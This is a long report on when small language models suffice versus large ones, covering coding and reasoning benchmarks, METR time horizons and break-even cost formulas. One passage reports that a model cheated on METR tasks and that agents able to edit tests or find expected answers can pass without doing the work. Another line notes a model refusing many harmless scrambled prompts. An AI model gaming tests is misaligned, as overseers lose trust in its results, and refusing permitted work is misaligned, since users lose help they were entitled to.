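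Real code also contains traps that exercises leave out, such as outdated comments. Gao and colleagues added misleading comments to short programs and asked models what the programs would output. GPT-5 lost no accuracy, the cheaper o4-mini lost 13.6% of its accuracy, and GPT-4.1, a large model without a reasoning mode, lost 30.5%. A reasoning mode may therefore matter more than size when a model works on an old repository.

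### How success falls as jobs get longer

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The version of the test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer.

Time horizons have grown fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the second figure literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite has too few long tasks to measure it precisely.

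A 50% chance of success is too low for most uses. At 80% success, the horizon for Opus 4.6 was only about an hour. If mistakes happened at a constant rate, as in the pⁿ formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about four hours at 80%. So the model fails more short tasks than the formula predicts, and its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

METR mostly measures models near the frontier, so there is no matching set of horizons for small models. But its method allows an estimate of how a difference in horizons would turn into a size gap. The method treats a task's difficulty as rising with the logarithm of the human time, which gives

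success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. A 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour imply that b is about 0.56. The table compares that large model with an invented small one whose 50% horizon is one hour.

| Human time for the task | Large model | Small model | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
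| 1 hour | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 3 hours | 68% | 35% | 33 points |
| 12 hours | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 150 hours | 20% | 6% | 14 points |

The gap in success rates is widest on tasks whose length falls between the two models' horizons, where the large model mostly succeeds and the small one mostly fails. It narrows again on very long tasks, as it does under the pⁿ formula, because both models usually fail.

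The fitted curve is too smooth for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming a straight line. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model that copes with three-minute tasks will therefore probably cope with half-hour ones, but going from half an hour to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. For someone choosing a model, the kind of work matters more than whether it takes a person five minutes or 25.

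The exact horizons are also uncertain because people differ in speed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate hardly changed under any variation of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than its estimate of any one model's horizon.

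Agents do worse on work that employees delegate to them than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI measured agents' performance on delegated work inside the company and published the results in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The rate varied greatly by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

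In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do at work. One extrapolation of METR's chart gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that the real horizon is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Part of the difference may arise because some tasks that employees delegate are vague or impossible, while every benchmark task has a clear goal. But real requests are often vague, so the lower number is safer for planning work.

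METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest evaluations of public models. One new task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models around acceptable, up from clearly below that a year earlier. Developers have trained models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and progress has been slower on tasks where it can't.

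### What tests catch and what they miss

Tests help small models most when a failure is obvious. If the weekend function returns Fridays, running it on a known calendar quickly shows the mistake, and the model can try again. In the terminal tasks, repeated attempts checked by tests cut the 9-billion-parameter model's 18-point deficit by more than half.

A program can pass its tests and still be unfit for use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI models. All but a few had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had previously accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

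METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After the adjustment, the models' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Some changes didn't fix the bug, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

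These figures are for a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current rejection rates may be lower.

The study included no small models, but it suggests that test scores can be a poor measure of how much a better model helps. Claude 4 Opus passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. A team that merges code without reading it benefits fully from the higher test score at first, but has more trouble later when someone needs to change that code. A team with strict reviewers benefits less, though a change that needs tidying is still closer to done than one that doesn't work.

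Models can also pass tests by cheating. METR couldn't give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An agent that can edit the tests or find the expected answers can score well without doing the work, so teams should keep acceptance tests where the agent can't change them.

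Security flaws are harder to catch because the program still works in normal use. For example, a function might look up a customer by pasting whatever name the user types into a database query. It passes every test that uses ordinary names, but an attacker who types a fragment of query language instead can make it return the whole customer table.

The models tested in TREAT were not dependable at finding such flaws. Gao and colleagues gave them single functions and asked which were vulnerable. About half had a known vulnerability, so guessing would score about 50%. The 26 models scored between 45.8% and 69.5%, and GPT-5 got 67.3%. Size helped little. Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 14 points, and o3-mini, which was second best at writing programs, scored at the level of guessing. Leading models have improved a good deal since then. The task also doesn't measure how often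 models write vulnerable code themselves.

### Matching the model to the job

A small model is the natural choice for completing lines, since a late suggestion is useless and a bad one takes only a keystroke to dismiss. A small model is also enough for short functions, scripts and database queries that someone can run on a known example. The person asking should write that example, or at least check it, because small models are much worse at writing tests. For self-contained, contest-style puzzles, a cheap model with reasoning mode is better value than a full-size model without it.

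A cheap commercial model is a reasonable first choice for fixing bugs in a repository with good tests, particularly when a maintainer reads each change anyway. It is a poor choice if the project has few tests or the fault could be anywhere in a large program. An open-weight model with under 15 billion parameters is riskier for this work, and a team that needs one for privacy can expect to retry often.

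For jobs that would take a person several hours, the best available model is usually worth its price, but its success rate on real work is 46%, so someone has to plan for failure. Splitting the job helps because a person can check each piece before the next one builds on it. Moving a billing system to a new provider, for example, might start with a function that converts an old payment record into the new format. A small model can write that function, and a person can test it on a few real records. The decision on how to handle half-completed refunds affects everything after it, and no test will catch a wrong choice, so it is better given to the large model and then to a person who knows the business.

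## Multi-step reasoning: where small models keep up and where they do not

A model with 3 billion parameters now scores about as well on competition mathematics as one with 671 billion, which is the strongest evidence against the common advice to reserve multi-step reasoning for large models. The scores match only when the problem states every fact needed to solve it, has an answer that a program can check, and resembles the problems in the small model's training. On questions that need outside knowledge or include irrelevant text, large models often score 15 to 40 points higher.

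### How models learn to reason in steps

A task needs multi-step reasoning when the model has to work out something the prompt doesn't contain and use it in a later step. Suppose a lease requires at least 60 days' notice and can end only on the last day of a quarter, and the tenant gives notice on 10 March. The model has to work out that the 60 days run to 9 May before it can work out that the lease ends on 30 June.

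Reasoning mode lets the model write down "9 May" before it answers, so later steps can refer back to the date. On graduate-level science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 55.9% with the mode on and 41.7% with it off, according to figures quoted in *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), a paper on a chip for running language models.

Developers teach models to use these steps well through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. A right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the credit for each attempt is

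(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every attempt gets a credit of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This method needs a known answer to each problem, but not a written-out solution. It can therefore be used on contest problems, logic puzzles and programs with tests, but not on pension advice.

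### A 3-billion-parameter model at competition level

Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, applied this method to very small models. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these models with about 30 others. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench uses programming contest problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

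| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

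AIME can no longer separate the best models, since one problem is worth more than 3 points and most large models in the comparison score above 90. Scores on IMO-AnswerBench are further from the maximum. On that benchmark, VibeThinker-3B trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 2 points and the best model in the comparison, Qwen3.6 Plus, by 7, but it leads the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B by 28. On this kind of problem, the choice of small model affects the score far more than moving from a good small model to a large one.

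The team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open-weight model for programming, and trained it in four stages:

1. Larger models wrote several solutions to each problem, the team discarded the wrong ones, and the small model learned to imitate the rest. A second round used only hard problems, which needed more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning and which an earlier VibeThinker model got wrong at least three times in four.
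2. Reinforcement learning followed, on mathematics, then code, then science, with the most weight on problems that the model solved about half the time. The mathematics stage ended with a small bonus for shorter correct solutions.
3. The team collected correct solutions from the versions of the model saved after each subject and trained a single model on them, so that it kept what it had learned in all three.
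4. A last round of reinforcement learning taught the model to follow instructions on matters such as format and the number of items.

*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar training raised the earlier model's AIME 2025 score from 4.3 to 74.4, above the 70.0 of DeepSeek R1. The model had 1.5 billion parameters throughout, so the gain came from training alone. The computing cost $7,800.

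Xu, Liu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker-3B on 32 programming problems from LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, which were too recent to be in most training data. The model succeeded on 123 of 128 first attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, points out that the other models' scores come from developers' reports and public leaderboards, each with its own set-up, so small differences in the table mean little. He also notes that the team published no tests that left out individual training stages. A developer who copies only some of the stages can't know how much of the result to expect.

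### Does reasoning compress and knowledge not?

The VibeThinker team explains these results with its Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, checkable reasoning fits into few parameters because it consists of a few reusable skills, such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting errors. Broad knowledge needs many parameters because it consists of many separate facts.

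The GPQA-Diamond scores partly support the second half. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.7, between 20 and 40 points behind the leading models of 2025. VibeThinker-3B trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 12 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 22. After correcting for lucky guesses on GPQA's four-option questions, the gap with Gemini 3 Pro is probably about 29 points.

Extra attempts don't help much with missing knowledge either. The team had VibeThinker-3B try each problem 32 times, list five key claims from each attempt and check them, then choose the answer with the most reliable support. An attempt with one failed claim counted for about a third as much as an attempt with none (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This removed about half of the remaining errors on AIME 2026 but only about a tenth on GPQA-Diamond.

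But other small models do better on the same questions. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by 6 points, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, comes within a point of DeepSeek V3.2. So size can't be the whole reason for VibeThinker's shortfall. Part of the reason may be that VibeThinker was developed from a model built for programming.

The evidence for the first half of the hypothesis is weaker outside competitions. In June 2026 a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, ran VibeThinker-3B on 80 small logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. These puzzles need no outside knowledge and a program can check the answers, so a general reasoning skill should carry over. The model got 54 right on the first try. With retries for badly formatted answers, its accuracy reached at most 85%, about the same as a Qwen3.5-4B compressed to 4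 bits, although VibeThinker leads that model by 28 points on olympiad problems. Another user had it write linear algebra routines from research papers and found its code much worse than Qwen's. The developers replied that they had targeted contest-style problems and that the model does not support tools.

These two tests are informal, and the second gives no scores. They still suggest a narrower version of the hypothesis, that skill compresses well only for the kinds of problem the model practised.

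*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that small reasoning models got stuck for lack of a fact more often than larger ones, particularly in science. Thinking again rarely helped, but outside information often did. Small models were also worse at using a relevant hint in their reasoning, so supplying the facts in the prompt would not close the gap.

### Reasoning outside competitions

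The best comparison on other kinds of reasoning comes from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven models on 11 existing tests, first with the question alone and then with irrelevant text added. The table shows results on seven of the tests for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model with a reasoning mode, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from mid-2025. The random text is an unrelated document, and the look-alike text resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it.

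| Test | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gap | Gap with random text | Gap with look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 82.7% | 87.7% | 5 | 21 | 24 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.7% | 84.4% | 18 | 32 | 9 |
| Mixed hard puzzles (BBEH-Mini) | 33.5% | 70.2% | 37 | 41 | 12 |
| Combining several documents (MultihopRAG) | 75.8% | 84.0% | 8 | 15 | 4 |
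| Combining several documents (Musique) | 70.0% | 87.3% | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| Customer service agent, shop | 48.7% | 74.8% | 26 | 32 | 5 |
| Customer service agent, airline | 46.0% | 52.0% | 6 | 0 | 8 |

On clean prompts, the gap between small and large models is narrowest in competition mathematics, supposedly the hardest kind of reasoning. It is widest, at 37 points, on BBEH-Mini, which includes logic grids, date arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Few of these tasks need specialist knowledge, so the gap is further evidence that skill at contest problems doesn't carry over to reasoning in general.

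The customer service tests come closest here to measuring planning. The model has to look up a customer's order, work out what the company's policy allows and make the changes in the right sequence. It gets credit only if it succeeds on every repeated attempt. The large model was well ahead on the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, both models failed about half the time, and the larger one would be a poor purchase for that work.

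Irrelevant text in the prompt affected the choice between small and large models most in mathematics. With one random document added, the small model fell from 82.7% to 60.0% on the same AIME problems, while the large one fell only to 81.3%. A small reasoning model is therefore much less attractive when users paste a whole email thread above a calculation.

Look-alike text, by contrast, also hurt the large model. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, and most gaps in the last column are narrow for that reason. Removing the look-alike text works better than switching to a larger model.

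Training can also help. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B an extra reward during reinforcement learning for picking out the useful information. With random documents in the prompt, its average score over the 11 tests rose from 35.7 to 55.5. With random chat history instead, it rose only from 34.8 to 40.8.

Small models without a reasoning mode lose much more accuracy than models with one when a problem contains irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of arithmetic word problems aimed at low-resource languages, Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% when such details were added, while models with a reasoning mode lost 14 to 20 points. The most disruptive details were quantities that belonged to someone else in the story, such as how many apples a neighbour has. Being somewhat larger does not by itself prevent these losses. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, fell from about 77% to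 50% on the logic problems in *QMFOL* (2026) when they included 20 distracting statements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 fell much less.

### Rewording and contradictions

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can solve problems only in their familiar form. It rewrites AIME problems in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged, such as reversing the word order, and tells the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts. The average accuracy of open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters fell by up to 54%.

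People rarely send text written backwards, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested milder changes that keep the meaning, such as typing errors. Average scores fell by up to about 21%, and the leading commercial models were sensitive in much the same way as smaller open-weight ones. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a weak reason to buy a large model, though having irrelevant text in the prompt is a stronger one.

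In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems into one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model they tested, whatever its size, did worse than when the prompt contained only that problem, so someone with ten calculations should send ten separate requests.

Models have the most trouble when premises contradict each other. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models rules with made-up names, such as "if A then B, if B then C", and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. Most models scored 95% to 100% even on chains of 128 rules. When another premise denied one of the middle items, so that the right response was "indeterminate", all five small models without a reasoning mode scored zero, as did two models of 24 and 27 billion parameters. Models with a reasoning mode scored between 8%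 and 73%, and the larger ones did not clearly do better.

The scores on long chains are less impressive than they look, because the right answer to every uncontradicted chain was "true". A model that always answered "true" would score 100% on those chains and 0% on the contradictions, which is close to how the models without a reasoning mode scored. The prompt also didn't tell the models to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict, so some may have understood the label differently.

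However, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on real mathematics problems. It tested models on 164 competition problems, each with an added contradictory premise. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small model trained on mathematics, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B used up its 16,000-token allowance without reaching a verdict on 79% of attempts.

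Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may encourage models to look for an answer even when a problem doesn't have one, because every training problem does. This matters in ordinary work, where two documents often disagree about a date or a price. A small model given both may choose one figure and calculate correctly from it without mentioning the conflict.

### What reasoning mode costs

Providers usually bill intermediate steps as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that these steps made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run in reasoning mode. Wei et al. report that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model, from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. An answer to an AIME 2026 problem grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. At 100 tokens a second, the user would wait 114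 seconds instead of 46.

A small model loses its price advantage when it writes more extra tokens than its lower price makes up for:

tokens written by the small model / tokens written by the large model > large model's price per token / small model's price per token.

In *DAGGER*, models with a reasoning mode wrote about 5.2 times as many tokens as standard ones, or 3,128 per problem. If a small reasoning model costs a fifth as much per token as a larger model that answers directly, it ends up slightly more expensive. The extra tokens matter little when the price ratio is 80, as between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. An 11,400-token answer from Haiku costs about 0.6 cents, while a 600-token answer from Fable costs 2.4 cents. For answers of equal length, even the 32 attempts that VibeThinker-3B used for its best scores would cost less than one answer from a model 80 times the price,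 but more than one from a model 30 times the price.

The number of tokens also varies widely among cheap models, and longer answers are not always more accurate. On four mathematics benchmarks in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 987 tokens per answer and got 69.6% right, while Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 4,945 tokens and got 52.3% right. Lee and colleagues found that when the prompt contained distracting text, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer.

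List prices can mislead even when a model produces no reasoning tokens. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routers for agents, Qwen3.5-9B had the same input price as GPT-5-nano and a much lower output price, yet each query cost 29% more because it split the same input into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) concludes that buyers should compare the cost of completed tasks, measured for each model at a specific effort setting.

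Extra reasoning tokens don't improve answers to simple requests, so a model that lets the user turn reasoning off is more useful for a mix of simple and hard tasks. VibeThinker-3B doesn't have this option, as its developers explain in Hugging Face's *Thought process Bug In LM-Studio*.

### Which reasoning tasks suit a small model

A small model with a reasoning mode is a sensible choice for calculations, scheduling and puzzles when the prompt gives all the facts and little else. It suits the rota for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and also the lease question if the user copies out the two relevant clauses. A large model is safer if the prompt contains the whole 40-page lease or the answer depends on a country's tenancy law.

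The model's training matters as much as the task. Its developers should have used reinforcement learning on similar problems with checkable answers, and the documentation usually lists which kinds they used. VibeThinker-3B's documentation recommends the model for mathematics, coding and science problems with checkable answers, and states that the team did not train it to call tools or work as a programming agent. For a buyer with scheduling problems, a high AIME score is only a reason to try the model on twenty old schedules.

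Most small models are poorly suited to customer service work that involves looking up records and applying a policy, and to questions that combine specialist knowledge with inference. When the source documents may contradict each other, paying for a somewhat larger open-weight model is unlikely to help. It is better to ask the model, in a separate request, to list every date and amount that appears in more than one document, and to have a person settle the conflicts before any calculation begins.

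## Working out whether the cheaper model is cheaper after errors

A cheaper model saves money only if its extra mistakes cost less than the difference in price. For short requests at current prices, the saving often disappears once a bad output costs more than a dollar or two, which is a few minutes of an employee's time. On longer jobs the price difference is larger, so the cheaper model can still save money when its mistakes cost more. In a coding comparison that Amazon published in December 2026, the cheaper model saved money as long as each failed task cost less than about $64.

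### The break-even loss

The expected cost of one item is

price + (1 − pass rate) × loss per bad output.

The loss is what a bad output costs on average in wasted time, rework or harm. Setting the two models' expected costs equal and solving for the loss gives the break-even point:

break-even loss = (large model's price − small model's price) / (large model's pass rate − small model's pass rate).

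The small model is cheaper overall only below this figure. The table gives two worked examples with invented numbers.

| Task | Small model's price | Large model's price | Small model's pass rate | Large model's pass rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | $0.002 | $0.03 | 94% | 96% | $1.40 |
| Coding tasks | $0.05 | $0.50 | 65% | 85% | $2.25 |

The size gap is ten times as wide for coding, but so much more money is at stake on each coding task that the two thresholds are close together.

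Whether a loss exceeds the threshold depends on how people use the output. Suppose a supervisor reads short digests of support calls to decide which recordings to open. A bad digest wastes about a minute, or $0.50 at $30 an hour. Counting errors, the small model costs $0.032 per digest and the large one $0.050, a saving of $1,800 on 100,000 digests. If the summary is instead a medical note, a doctor who spots a mistake might spend five minutes correcting it, or $10 at $120 an hour. With the same prices and pass rates, the small model costs $0.60 per note and the large one $0.43. The loss can also be much greater than $10, because a missing allergy that nobody spots could injure the patient.

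When the two pass rates are close, a small error in measuring them changes the break-even loss a lot. If the true gap on summaries is 1 point, the break-even loss is $2.80, and if it is 3 points, $0.93. In both cases, the digest and the note fall on opposite sides of the break-even loss. A task whose mistakes cost about $1.50 each could go to either model, because the expected costs are nearly equal.

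### Current prices

The Claude prices in the table come from Anthropic. The Ergo price comes from *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). The prices of Ministral 8B and 3B, two small open-weight models, come from the software company Akka, which quotes the rates on Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock. The last column is the cost of a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, roughly the transcript of an hour-long call and a two-page summary.

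| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.03 |
| Amazon Ergo | $1 | $3 | $0.013 |
| Ministral 8B | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.0017 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0015 |
| Ministral 3B | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.0011 |

The invented summary prices are therefore close to what Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 charge for such a request.

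Two details of Anthropic's pricing reduce the price advantage of its small model, Haiku. Haiku's rates rise fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so Fable then costs 16 times as much as Haiku instead of 80. Anthropic also charges less for text that a model has already processed in an earlier request, such as a long set of instructions. This discount is larger for the large models, so Fable costs 20 times as much as Haiku for reused text.

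Discounts that apply equally to both models also favour the large one. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, which halves the price difference between the models and therefore the break-even loss, from $1.40 to $0.70 in the summary example.

### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents, on December 1, 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion at a time, so it is cheap to run despite its size. The same decision rule applies to it.

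Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of them at an average cost of $1.41, and Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, which implies about $14.10 per Opus task. The break-even loss is then

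($14.10 − $1.41) / (0.853 − 0.654) ≈ $64.

If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, Ergo and Opus have the same expected cost when a failed task takes about 38 minutes to repair. If a repair takes 20 minutes, the expected cost is about $13 with Ergo and $19 with Opus. If it takes two hours, the expected cost is about $71 with Ergo and $44 with Opus.

The pass rates are almost the same as in the invented coding example, but the threshold is 28 times as high because these jobs use far more tokens. Bigger jobs also take longer to repair, so a high threshold doesn't necessarily favour the cheap model.

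Whether the cheaper model is still cheaper after errors depends heavily on the kind of coding. In Amazon's tests, Ergo, the cheaper model, beat Opus 5.5 on the public benchmark DeepSWE by 74.2% to 71.3%, so it is the better choice there whatever an error costs. On Amazon's set of very long tasks, Ergo completed 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. A higher price doesn't guarantee a higher pass rate. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5 but completed only 78.7% of the tasks in the main comparison.

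The cost ratio also varies from job to job. Opus costs four times as much as Ergo for input and nearly seven times as much for output, so a tenfold difference per task suggests that Opus also used more tokens. *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, by the developer Bien, describes a job where Ergo produced 23% more output tokens than Opus. The job was to turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo's run cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus's cost $1.04, and both took about 3.7 minutes. Opus's result contained 32 verified links and Ergo's 20, so each extra link cost 6 or 7 cents, much less than paying a person to find one. Each model ran only once, so the difference could be luck, but cost per extra item is the right measure for a job whose output is a list.

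### Errors that a check catches and errors that nobody notices

The loss per bad output depends heavily on whether anyone catches the error. If a test catches it, the loss is usually another attempt, but if nobody notices, the loss is whatever damage the error does later.

If tests catch every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, a model needs 1 / pass rate attempts on average, so an accepted result costs the price per attempt / pass rate. On Amazon's figures, that is $2.16 for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus. Ergo is much cheaper when the tests are perfect and no one is waiting for the result.

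With imperfect tests, some bad outputs get through. The cost of an accepted result is then

(price + silent-error rate × loss per silent error) / (1 − caught-error rate),

where both rates are shares of all attempts. The top of the fraction is the expected cost of one attempt, and the bottom is the chance that the attempt gets past the check.

In this invented example, a model does two tasks. The first is copying a delivery address from an email into an order. This is easy, but if the model copies the wrong address and that address is real, no software can detect the error. The second is writing a database query from a description, which is hard, though tests catch 98% of the bad queries. Each undetected error costs $20, whether it sends a parcel to the wrong house or puts a wrong figure in a report.

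| | Copying an address | Writing a query |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's pass rate on one attempt | 97% | 60% |
| Large model's pass rate on one attempt | 99% | 85% |
| Share of errors that a check catches | None | 98% |
| Small model's price per attempt | $0.002 | $0.05 |
| Large model's price per attempt | $0.03 | $0.50 |
| Small model's cost per accepted result | $0.60 | $0.35 |
| Large model's cost per accepted result | $0.23 | $0.66 |

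The large model is cheaper for the easy task and the small model for the hard one, the opposite of the common advice. The small model's error rate on addresses is only 2 points higher, but each extra error costs the full $20.

If the tests in the example catch fewer than about 95% of the bad queries, the large model becomes cheaper on hard tasks too. Tests on real software projects are often much weaker than that, as METR's study of model-written changes showed.

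A model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so a sensible set-up stops after a few attempts and passes the task to a person or a larger model.

### Human checking and hidden tokens

Unless something flags the failures, a person has to read every output to find them. The research firm Signal65 tested Claude Fable 5.1 on office jobs and estimated that, at its failure rate, a company running 10,000 jobs a month would have about 140 failures to catch. At one minute per output and $30 an hour, reading all 10,000 would take 167 hours and cost $5,000, or about $36 for each failure found.

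One minute of reading costs $0.50, about 18 times the price difference in the summary example. If someone will read every summary whichever model wrote it, the cost of reading doesn't affect the comparison. But if a team would check only the small model's summaries and use the large model's unread, the small model costs more overall.

Reasoning tokens also add to the bill. In one step of Bien's test, Ergo used 4,749 output tokens to review the style of a text, and about 300 of them were visible. All 4,749 tokens cost 1.4 cents at Ergo's price and would cost 9.5 cents at Opus's.

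A new model version can change the bill by more than its list price suggests. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut token prices by 20% and said typical workloads would cost about 40% less. Those figures imply about a quarter fewer tokens per job, which is another reason to put a measured cost per task into the formula. *Claude Opus 5 vs Nova 2.0 Lite*, from Artificial Analysis, calculates this cost by adding up the charges for input, reused input, reasoning and answers, then dividing by the number of tasks.

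### Waiting time

Ergo took 14.3 minutes per task in Amazon's test. Amazon says this is about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5, which implies about 50 minutes for Opus. If an engineer paid $100 an hour did nothing but wait, the extra time with Opus would cost about $60 per task. Adding that to the price difference raises the break-even loss from $64 to about $360. If the engineer does other work in the meantime, or the tasks run overnight, the break-even loss stays at $64.

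Buyers can also pay for speed. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that writes output up to 2.5 times as quickly. On a 50-minute task, this would add about $14 and save at most 30 minutes, which is worth $50 if someone is waiting. The actual saving would be smaller, because an agent spends part of its time running tests and other programs that a faster model doesn't speed up.

### Running a model on one's own hardware

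An open-weight model is free to download, but its user pays for the computing. Fortune (2026) reports that this is often still cheaper than using the most advanced commercial models. For a small model, though, the relevant comparison is with renting the same model from a hosting company. Suppose a server costs $2,000 a month to rent, power and maintain. At the Bedrock rate for Ministral 8B, that would buy about 13 billion tokens, enough for 1.2 million requests of the size in the price table. A company with 50,000 requests a month would save nothing by running its own server.

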